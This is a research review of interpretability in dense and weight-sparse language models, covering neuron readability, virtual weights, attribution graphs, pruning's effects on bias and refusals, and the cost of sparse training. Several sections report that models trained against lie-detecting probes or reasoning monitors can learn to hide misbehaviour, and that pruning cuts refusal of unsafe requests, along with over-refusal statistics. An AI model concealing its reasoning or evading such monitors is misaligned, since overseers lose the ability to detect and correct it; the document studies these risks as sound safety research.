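A neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a dense language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The neuron in the first section that represents French with positive values and chess with negative ones would count as two poles with one job each. That neuron is a textbook example of superposition, so a high share of poles with one main job is only weak evidence against the superposition hypothesis.

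The estimate also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as the same job or different ones. Related activations can also be mistaken for unrelated ones. Some of this neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat", but Cammarata's tool did not detect the connection because it processed only the preceding text. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns against treating the percentage as precise.

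Other researchers disagreed about how much the essay had established. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

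### Testing the neurons of a larger model

Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept only the most strongly active 7.8% of neurons in the experts the model had selected and set the rest to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss was 2, it would rise to 2.058, and perplexity would increase by about 6%.

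This partly answers the objection that SoLU neurons could have extra meanings when weakly active. If weak activations contribute little to a model's predictions, the strong ones account for most of what needs explaining. However, a small average loss can still include large losses on rare kinds of text.

The team also traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, then sorted these patterns into groups called modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

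AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the team tested in three ways:

- **Prediction.** A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The model estimated the neuron's activation at each token. Putting these estimates in place of a deleted neuron recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored, in text where the neuron was strongly active.
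- **Writing new text.** The model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The first test is easier than it sounds because random text rarely mentions any American state. A description as vague as "American states" would probably do well for the Colorado neuron. The other two tests require a more detailed description, but they also focus on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

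Neurons can also look more confusing from their inputs than from their outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one of the Gospels. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to predict "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

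Neurons like these can be useful without any extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

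### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's 7.8% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to be kept on each token to limit the increase in loss to 2.9%.

| Dense model family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 |
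| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number grew 36-fold. A person trying to explain everything behind one prediction would therefore have more neurons to examine in the larger model, even if each had a clear meaning. A single task can need far fewer neurons, as the grammar circuit did.

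Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when the count includes its "shared expert", a part that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Their rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

The experts' neurons may also look clearer than they are because the router has already sorted the tokens. This could affect Herbst and colleagues' results too. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself. The group also plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

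The choice of text could also matter. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked what prompts and documents Goodfire had used, and suggested testing neurons on nonsense, jailbreaks, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. The post has no new measurements, but its point is important for safety because an inspector most needs to understand a model when it behaves unexpectedly, and descriptions based on ordinary text may fail on unusual inputs.

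### How readable neurons can have unreadable weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that at most 1.5% of the individual weights they sampled in dense models passed their strictest test. Both this result and Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main function can be right, because a neuron adds up thousands of weighted inputs.

A neuron can have a clear function even when none of its individual weights does. Suppose a neuron detects French by combining small signals from 200 channels. Each signal adds 0.05, for a total of 10. Deleting one weight reduces the total to 9.95, so the neuron still detects French.

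The channels themselves can also be arbitrary. Suppose the residual stream has just two channels, with values 3 and 4, and a neuron reads only the first. Its weights are 1 and 0, so its input is 3. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees changes the values to −0.71 and 4.95. If the neuron's weights rotate the same way, both become 0.71, and the input is still 3 (0.71 × −0.71 + 0.71 × 4.95, apart from rounding). Such a rotation in a dense model would make the individual weights completely different but leave every neuron's activations exactly the same, provided that all the weights that read from or write to the stream change to match and the normalisation steps are adjusted.

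Neurons don't have this freedom, because each one passes its own sum through a function such as ReLU. This may explain why Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits in neurons than in the channels that neurons write to. Ordinary training doesn't have to give each channel a meaning, though it may favour some channels over others.

Sparse training restricts how a model's channels can be rotated. If each neuron is limited to 20 inputs, almost any rotation would spread those inputs over all 2,048 channels and break the limit. Single weights are therefore more likely to be meaningful in a sparse model, a benefit that readable neurons in dense models don't provide.

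### Connections that make predictions worse

Researchers can study how two parts of a dense model are connected by combining all the routes between them. For each channel of the residual stream, they multiply the weight with which one part writes to the channel by the weight with which the other reads from it, then add up the results. This total is called a virtual weight, and rotating the stream doesn't change it.

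Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, calculated virtual weights for a one-layer transformer. The model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are 16.8 million possible direct connections from an input token to a predicted one. These all pass through 256 channels, and only about 2.1 million ordinary weights determine them, so training can't set each connection separately. Some end up with values that don't help the model.

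For example, the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, so it has little effect, and any effect it does have makes the prediction worse. A person who read only the largest weights would mistake this interference for something the model had learned.

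The researchers tried to remove such connections by deleting the virtual weights that changed the model's predictions least. Deleting 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. But the full set contains about 331 million virtual weights, including those that involve MLP features and attention. Keeping 15% leaves about 50 million, which is 17 times the number of ordinary weights in the original model. Nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample appeared to reduce the loss, so removing every harmful one would still leave tens of millions.

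This is evidence that the connections in dense networks aren't clean. It doesn't refute Cammarata's claim about neurons, because the connection from "IN" to "utions" doesn't pass through any. The model is also tiny, and Liu, Liu and Gore found that interference shrank as toy networks got wider. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that dividing up the same model differently would produce a simpler set of connections.

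### Splitting the weights of a trained model

One way to divide up a dense model is to replace each of its weight matrices with two sparse ones. Yan and colleagues call this sparse weight decomposition. The first matrix connects the inputs to a set of intermediate units, and the second connects those units to the outputs. For example, a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1 million weights. With 1,000 intermediate units, each connected to 50 inputs and 50 outputs, the two sparse matrices that replace it have only 100,000 nonzero weights in total.

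The two sparse matrices usually can't reproduce the original exactly. The program adjusts one while holding the other fixed, then swaps them and repeats, keeping only a set number of nonzero weights. It fits them to the original outputs on a sample of real text, so that the limited weights are used for the kinds of input the model actually receives.

Yan and colleagues first replaced a single matrix in several models, including one with 27 billion weights. Their method used less than 1% as much data as transcoders of similar accuracy and produced circuits with fewer edges. When they instead factorised one GPT-2 matrix exactly into two dense matrices, the circuits were larger, so the sparse connections mattered and not just the extra units.

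They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights. Errors built up across the layers, and the loss was 3.90. Retraining the nonzero weights while keeping their positions fixed lowered the loss to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but it needed 2.88 billion tokens, compared with 20.6 million for the decomposition. The decomposition's figure excludes GPT-2's original training, but a developer who already has a dense model wouldn't need to repeat that training.

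On two of the four tasks, the circuits in the two models were similar in size. On the other two, deleting the circuit reduced the decomposed model's performance but barely hurt, or even improved, the sparse-trained model's performance.

However, the comparison used about 68% sparsity, far less than OpenAI's most readable models. In one GPT-2 experiment, Yan and colleagues split the 12 MLP output matrices into about 9,200 units, or 767 per matrix. At 50% sparsity, each unit would still have about 1,500 connections. The retrained model may also compute some answers differently from the original, which would reintroduce the fidelity gap that the method is meant to avoid.

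Parameter decomposition allows each part to have many connections but aims for only a few parts to matter on any one input. An early version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, splits a model's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. Training favours simple parts and the use of only a few at a time. Later versions, including the one Bushnaq and colleagues used, restrict each part to reading one pattern across its inputs and writing one pattern across its outputs.

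One such part of the example transformer's 2,048 × 8,192 weight matrix needs only 10,240 numbers, although none of them has to be zero. The patterns can cover any combination of channels, so rotating the residual stream doesn't make the part more complicated. This avoids the problem with single weights in dense models, but a person still has to work out what the patterns mean.

Finding the parts is also difficult. When Yan and colleagues applied Bushnaq and colleagues' original method to one GPT-2 matrix, it did not reproduce the model's behaviour closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so they used a modified version that matched the matrix's outputs instead of the whole model's predictions.

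### What attribution graphs leave out

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by explaining one prediction at a time. An attribution graph starts from the model's answer to one prompt and traces it back to the features or neurons that contributed to it. Anthropic researchers chose this approach partly to avoid interference weights, because a connection between two features has no effect on a prompt where the first feature is inactive.

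The method treats parts of the computation as fixed so that it can divide the credit for an answer. Suppose an attention head gives one token 90% of its attention and copies a value of 5 from it, which contributes 4.5 to the result. The method holds the 90% fixed and attributes the 4.5 to whatever produced the value. The resulting graph therefore shows what the head copied but not why the head attended to that token.

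For OpenAI's string-closing circuit, a graph that holds attention fixed would show that the model copied the type of quotation mark to the end of the string. It would leave out channel 985, which lets the attention layer find the opening quote. Arora and colleagues' graphs of neurons also hold attention fixed.

Graphs built from transcoders also leave some of the model's computation unexplained, because a transcoder only approximates the MLP layer it replaces. The difference goes into an error term, which affects the answer but has no readable meaning. Graphs built from neurons avoid this problem because the neurons belong to the original model.

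Both kinds of graph describe a model's behavior only on the prompts that researchers choose. If a model behaves badly after a rare phrase, a graph of its response to an ordinary question may not show the connections responsible. Those connections are still in the weights, but finding them without knowing the phrase means separating them from millions of others, including the ones that never do anything useful.

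## Does sparse training carry a safety cost?

No published study appears to have measured the safety of models trained to be sparse for interpretability. Gao and colleagues tested their models only on Python tasks, and Drori's models only continue simple stories. Neither kind of model answers or refuses requests, so most safety tests would not work on them. The evidence about safety costs is therefore indirect and comes mostly from networks that engineers pruned to make them smaller, usually by removing between 30% and 90% of the weights.

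### Uneven damage

A small change in average performance can hide a large failure. If one kind of input makes up 1% of a test, and a model's accuracy on those inputs falls from 95% to 5%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points. Dangerous requests are rare in most text, so a failure of this kind could barely change the pretraining loss.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for such failures in image classifiers. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each level of sparsity, gradually deleting the smallest weights during training. At 90% sparsity, average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 76.7% for the dense networks.

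They then checked which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had changed by significantly more or less than the average. They found 68 such classes at 30% sparsity, 170 at 50%, 372 at 70% and 637 at 90%. Their threshold would flag about 50 classes by chance, so the count at 30% sparsity means little, but the other counts are far above 50. Some classes did better than average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

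At 90% sparsity, the pruned networks usually disagreed with the dense ones on about one image in ten. These images were hard even for a dense network, which classified 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. In a study, 85 people judged that 44% of a sample of these images needed fine distinctions, such as between two species of crab, compared with 9% of other images. They also found that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the disagreements were not real mistakes.

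Pruning also made the networks less robust. At 90% sparsity, they were 40% less accurate than the dense networks on images with one kind of grainy noise, but only 8% less accurate on images with altered brightness. Hooker and colleagues suggest that networks use much of their extra capacity for rare and unusual cases.

*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) identifies two reasons why some groups of examples suffer more. One is the size of a group's gradient, which measures how steeply its loss changes as the weights change. The other is curvature, which measures how quickly that slope changes. If pruning moves the weights by a distance *d*, a group's loss rises by at most about

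*g* × *d* + ½ × *h* × *d*²

where *g* is the size of the group's gradient and *h* is its greatest curvature. With *d* = 0.1, a group with *g* = 0.1 and *h* = 2 loses at most 0.02, while one with *g* = 1 and *h* = 10 could lose 0.15.

Small groups tend to have larger gradients because, once training has settled, the groups' gradients cancel out when each is weighted by its share of the data. If one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, the smaller group's gradient is nine times as large. The study also reports that a simple retraining technique largely removes the disparity.

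### Bias and refusals in pruned language models

In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested three language models on 12,148 questions about people of different ages, religions and other groups. None of the questions contained enough information to answer, so the right response was always "unknown". A model that guessed at random would choose the stereotyped answer a third of the time. The table shows their results for the one-step pruning method Wanda.

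| Model | Rise in perplexity at 50% sparsity | Stereotyped answers, dense | At 50% sparsity | At 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

At 50% sparsity, Mistral had the smallest rise in perplexity but by far the largest rise in stereotyped answers. Guessing can't explain Mistral's rate, which was well above the one-third expected by chance. Perplexity rose more in the other two models, but they became no more biased. The rise in perplexity was therefore a poor guide to the change in bias.

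The figures at 70% sparsity are harder to interpret because they are close to what guessing would produce. Gemma's share of "unknown" answers fell from 93% to 34%, so it had mostly lost the ability to recognise that a question had no answer. Losing that ability is a serious failure, but it isn't evidence that Gemma acquired a new prejudice.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared ways of compressing language models on more than 40 datasets, including tests of truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy. With half its weights removed by Wanda, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning. Its accuracy on a set of questions about social bias fell from 79% to 50%, while that of Qwen-2.5-7B fell only from 83% to 79%. von Rad and colleagues conclude that a compressed model's performance doesn't indicate whether its safety has survived.

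*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) also found that pruning generally made models less trustworthy. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost nearly 10% of its robustness score. Regular patterns of zeros, which chips can exploit, did more damage than scattered ones.

Removing parts of a model can also make it refuse fewer unsafe requests. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that removing whole layers from several families of small models lowered the share of unsafe requests they refused from between 66% and 97% to between 29% and 51%. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model on only a million tokens from a mixture that included safety examples restored this behaviour. Retraining on a different mixture, with no safety examples, produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

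Pruning can even make a model refuse more often. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), researchers removed weights associated with unsafe answers, and refusals on one set of harmful requests rose from 56% to 93%. Other methods try to limit the damage from ordinary pruning:

- *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) protects the parts of a model involved in safe behaviour, and reports refusal rates up to 50% higher than a standard method gives for the same computation.
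- *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) takes bias into account when choosing weights to remove. It produced fewer unsafe responses than ordinary SparseGPT in all three model families tested.

The harm therefore depends on which weights engineers remove and what they do afterwards, as well as on how many they remove.

### Why sparse training may be different

Most of these language models learned to behave safely while dense, and pruning then removed weights that their safe behaviour may have relied on. Rath and Maliakkal ran Wanda on 128 samples of ordinary web text to decide which weights mattered. Such text contains few requests that a model should refuse, so a weight needed mainly for refusals could look unimportant.

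A developer could instead apply the limit on weights before safety training begins. The sparse model would then learn to refuse requests with the connections it has, and no later pruning would remove them. This is plausible because the retraining results show that models can recover safe behaviour after losing whole layers.

Hooker and colleagues deleted weights during training and still found uneven damage, which is a reason for caution. But they compared networks of the same width, and the sparse ones were less accurate overall. A developer could widen a sparse model until it matched a dense model's loss, and the extra neurons might restore its performance on rare cases. Gao and colleagues found that their sparse and dense models did poorly on largely the same tokens, which is mildly reassuring. But common tokens dominate that comparison, and Python code contains little that bears on safety.

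A direct test would take a sparse and a dense model with equal pretraining loss, give both the same safety training, and compare their refusals, biases and robustness. Researchers could also use Hooker and colleagues' method to look for inputs on which several sparse models disagree with several dense ones. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it could pick out unusual cases for people to examine.

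### Behaviour that depends on a few weights

According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) and *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), a language model's safe behaviour can depend on a small part of its network. Sparse training might concentrate this behaviour further, making it easier to inspect and to damage.

A person can follow how OpenAI's sparse model closes a string because the task uses only a few nodes, but the model fails at the task without them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that single weights also tend to matter more in sparse models. If a refusal depended on a handful of such weights, an inspector could examine all of them, but later training for an unrelated purpose might accidentally disrupt them.

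*Addition by Subtraction* aims to make safety training sturdier by spreading safe behaviour over more neurons, so that it survives the loss of any few of them. This conflicts with sparse training's aim of keeping each behaviour in a small circuit, although a model could in principle have several small circuits that each produce a refusal. An inspector could read them one at a time, and all of them would have to fail before the model complied with a harmful request.

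The danger from deliberate damage also depends on who has the weights. Outsiders can edit a model only if its developer has released it for download. A readable model might therefore be safer if its weights stay private and riskier if they are released. No published experiment appears to have compared how well safety training survives in sparse and dense models.

### False assurance

A developer might use circuits in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the developer finds a simple circuit that detects dangerous topics and triggers a refusal, then argues that the model will refuse dangerous requests because the detector responds to all of them. If the full model relies on something else, such as wording typical of the test prompts, the argument fails even though every step in the circuit diagram makes sense. This is a realistic concern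 because the search in Drori's experiments found circuits that followed a different rule from the full model.

As a rough illustration of how much incorrect circuits could matter, suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, inspecting a correct circuit reveals the flaw 90% of the time, and sound models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being flawed. If 40% of circuits are wrong and never reveal the flaw, that chance rises to about 5%. Inspection still lowers the risk from 10%, but a developer who trusted every circuit would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of more than four.

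Even a correct circuit may not be enough for a safety case, because it shows only one way the model produces a behaviour, and a safety case usually has to rule out other ways of producing a dangerous one. For example, a refusal circuit might describe exactly what happens with English requests while the model handles other languages differently. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that many of their explanations of single weights failed even on new text of the same general kind, and they say that whether the explanations hold for other kinds of text is a separate question.

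False assurance can also come from misinterpreting a dense model or trusting a behavioural test too much. A circuit made of individual weights is specific enough to be proved wrong, but it may also be more persuasive than a vague explanation because it looks complete. Developers could reduce the risk by requiring each circuit to predict how the full model behaves on new inputs, and by continuing to run their usual behavioural tests.

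### The dispute over training on interpretability

Pressure to look readable could also teach a model to hide what it is doing. Suppose a developer builds a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the model is lying, and penalises the model each time the probe detects a lie. The model can avoid the penalty either by lying less or by representing lies in a way the probe misses, and the developer might not notice the difference.

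*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once it becomes a target. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique", because developers need interpretability tools to find out when a model is misbehaving.

The argument intensified in February 2026, when Goodfire published *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which proposes using interpretability to see what a model would learn from each training example, then choosing which lessons to keep. If a model trains on maths solutions written in pirate slang, for instance, a developer might keep the maths and discard the slang. Goodfire acknowledges that simply blocking the changes related to pirates fails, because the model learns the slang another way.

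Goodfire's main example is a method for reducing hallucinations, or false claims that a model presents as fact. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used probes to find doubtful claims in the answers of Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with 12 billion weights. The model then had to keep, withdraw or correct each claim. Other probes scored its withdrawals and corrections, and training rewarded high scores.

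The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text written by the model in training. The model in training so couldn't fool the probes by changing its own activations, but it could still learn to write text that misled them. Goodfire says the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probes could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

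The trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations when it ran with the probes. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, and 13 came from the corrections fixing false claims. This is good evidence that probes can help a model catch its mistakes, but weaker evidence about deception, because a model has little incentive to hide an unintentional error.

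Goodfire's critics want developers to reserve interpretability for testing models and never use it in training. Goodfire suggests a compromise in which developers train with quick, lightweight tools and test with slower, more thorough ones. It concedes that this is hypothetical, and that the two sets of tools may share assumptions and therefore fail together.

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends the research without endorsing the technique's use in the most capable models. Nanda argues that all training optimises an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that a model that escapes one probe might not escape a different tool. Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep retraining during training, because these could push a model towards representations that no probe can read. A critic replied that AI companies tend to adopt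 a useful technique unless somebody has shown that it makes models hide from such tools, and that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with the critics about straightforward versions of this training in language models, but argues that the danger depends on whether the penalty can change the part of the system that the tool reads. For example, people feel bad when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, but the feeling doesn't directly change their belief that the friend is suffering. An AI system with separate parts for beliefs and desires might have a similar safeguard. Byrnes later added that such a system could still stumble on a plan that the tool misses, and learn to repeat it.

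### Can a model evade a limit on its weights?

The main objection to training on a lie detector does not apply to weight-sparse training, which uses no probe and only limits how many weights can be nonzero. A model can't evade this limit, because the training program enforces it at every step and anyone with the weights can check it by counting. The limit also doesn't single out lies or any other kind of computation, so it creates no special pressure to hide one.

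Sparse training limits the number of connections, but a model with few connections can still be hard to understand. Training rewards the model for predicting text well, so it benefits from making each remaining connection do more. A neuron with 20 on-or-off inputs can receive about a million different combinations. A model can also pack extra information into the strength of its activations or, as with softmax linear units, move computation to places researchers aren't measuring. A sparse model might therefore become less readable in some ways, though not in order to deceive anyone.

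A reader replying to Byrnes suggested that training on interpretability is acceptable if the training pressure favours clarity, as when a system learns by rewriting its own instructions in plain English. A weight limit works a little like this, but having few connections ensures clarity much less reliably than using plain English does.

The objection becomes stronger if developers also reward models for scoring well on interpretability tests. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that the share of weights with a reliable explanation could become a training target. But their test measures only where a weight matters, so a model could score well with weights that do something complicated in predictable places. The developer would then need a different test to tell whether the model had become easier to understand.

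Researchers already apply a milder form of this pressure when they compare training methods by the size of the resulting circuits. If the search for circuits favours small but wrong ones, researchers may choose methods that score well because of its errors. If a developer trained a sparse model against a lie detector, the original objection would apply in full.

### Possible safety gains

Sparse models could also make AI safer by exposing failures, as the bracket circuit exposed one on long lists. A circuit for refusals might reveal a kind of dangerous request that the model fails to refuse, and the developer could fix the problem before release. Behavioural tests find such gaps only if someone thinks of the right prompt.

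Gao and colleagues think a sparse stand-in for a dense model, trained only on a subject such as deception or refusal, could be useful for safety cases even if it doesn't explain the whole dense model. But the safety case would then depend on two uncertain assumptions, that the circuit describes the sparse model correctly and that the sparse model works like the dense one.

Refusal would be easier to study than deception. Researchers could probably train a small model to answer some requests and refuse others, but strategic deception may require a model that can plan ahead and keep track of what other people know. The sparse models built so far are far too limited for that. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large, so people might need AI systems to interpret them. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex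 tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Researchers could test the potential benefits on a small scale without waiting for such models. They could train a sparse model with a deliberate flaw, such as refusing a certain kind of request except after an unusual phrase, and ask a second team to find the flaw from the weights. A third team could search an equally capable dense model with the same flaw. If the team with the sparse model found the flaw more often, that would be direct evidence of a safety gain. But that team might also find a neat circuit and wrongly declare the model safe, which would be direct evidence of false assurance.

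## Would developers accept the cost?

Gao and colleagues don't expect developers to train their most capable models to be sparse. In a forum comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train new models for interpretability "a downside of our approach, that we put up with" because the resulting circuits are so clean.

A developer that would never sell a sparse model could still pay for a few to study, which would cost far less than making its commercial models sparse.

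### What the sparse models would be for

In a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao explains the reasoning behind the plan for a series of readable models, up to about the level of GPT-3. A readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model with 117 million weights, might contain recurring patterns that would help researchers train a readable GPT-2 more efficiently, and so on up the series. Even the first step is some way off. Gao says that neurons and connections picked at random from current sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao and colleagues think that fully explaining one model at the level of GPT-3 could help greatly in building a general theory of cognition.

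The team's other proposal is to build a sparse model that stands in for a dense one on a narrow subject such as deception or refusal. This would save compute because the sparse model would explain only the dense model's behavior on that subject. Gao and colleagues also hope sparse circuits will help AI systems that explain other models. They suspect these systems lack parts simple enough to describe, and that sparse circuits could supply them.

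### The price of a research model and of a product

If a dense model costs $100,000 to train, an equally capable sparse model would cost $10 million to $100 million, because it takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute. The same multiplier applies every time someone uses the model. It comes largely from the way chips handle scattered zeros.

| | Dense | Sparse, 100 times the compute | Sparse, 1,000 times |
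|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model of GPT-1's size | $10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Training run in the example above | $100,000 | $10 million | $100 million |
| Repeating GPT-3's training run | $440,000 | $44 million | $440 million |
| A frontier training run, if it costs $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| One answer, if it costs 1 cent | $0.01 | $1 | $10 |

The GPT-3 row is a rough calculation. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, and each weight takes about six arithmetic operations per token, which makes 3.15 × 10²³ operations. If H100 chips run at 40% of their top speed, the job takes about 221,000 chip-hours, or about $442,000 at $2 an hour. Training methods have improved since 2020, so a dense model as capable as GPT-3 should now cost less than this. The GPT-1 row is based on the same chips and an assumed 10 billion tokens.

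No amount of money can currently buy an interpretable GPT-3, because nobody has kept a sparse model interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If the multiplier stayed the same at GPT-3's size, which nobody knows, a large AI company could afford one even at the top of the price range. The next step up from today's sparse models seems to need much less compute, so the main limit there is probably research time.

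Interpreting a model also takes researchers' time. Gao and colleagues spent about a day tracing each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. If a researcher's day costs $1,000, explaining 10,000 behaviours at one a day would cost $10 million, as much as the cheaper sparse training run in the example.

Higher running costs are harder to accept for a product than for research, because a research team can limit how often it runs its model, while a company wants people to use its product as much as possible. A service that answers 10 million questions a day at 1 cent each spends $100,000 a day on computing. With an equally capable sparse model, it would spend $10 million to $100 million a day, as much as the entire sparse training run in the example.

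### Safety costs that developers have accepted

AI companies do pay for safety, so it is worth comparing what they have paid with these figures.

Anthropic screens its models' conversations with classifiers, smaller programs that look for requests such as how to make a chemical weapon. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported that an early version raised the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. They considered this practical for a real product. Anthropic still worked to reduce the extra computation, and its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reported an increase of about 1%.

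An answer that costs 1 cent from an ordinary model would cost about 1.24 cents with the early classifiers, 1.01 cents with the later ones, and $1 to $10 from a sparse model. Classifiers also leave the main model as capable as before, apart from the extra refusals. A developer can add them to any model, improve them separately from the model, and switch them off if they fail.

Even a sparse classifier would be expensive. If a dense classifier adds 1% to the cost of a service, an equally capable sparse one would add 100% to 1,000%.

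OpenAI researchers have also argued for accepting some losses to keep models' written reasoning readable. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that penalising a model heavily for bad intentions in its reasoning taught it to hide them. It concludes that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by leaving the reasoning alone, even when training on it would improve the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes another such tax, which is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it takes more computation. Neither paper commits OpenAI to a tax of a particular size. Monitoring written reasoning also already works on capable models, which sparse training does not yet do.

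### What a six-week delay costs

Developers have also accepted delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in September that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called this "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). One reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

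The delay may have slowed AI progress much less than it sounds. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed. As an experiment, the company also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve capabilities. Lifland expects this wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic continues it, postponing the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

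If the compute behind the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, it grows about 17% during Anthropic's six-week delay, which ends when training starts. A developer whose models needed 100 times the compute would be 3.3 years behind its rivals (4^3.3 ≈ 100), and at 1,000 times it would be five years behind. Those gaps would last as long as the multiplier did, and customers would also pay more for every answer.

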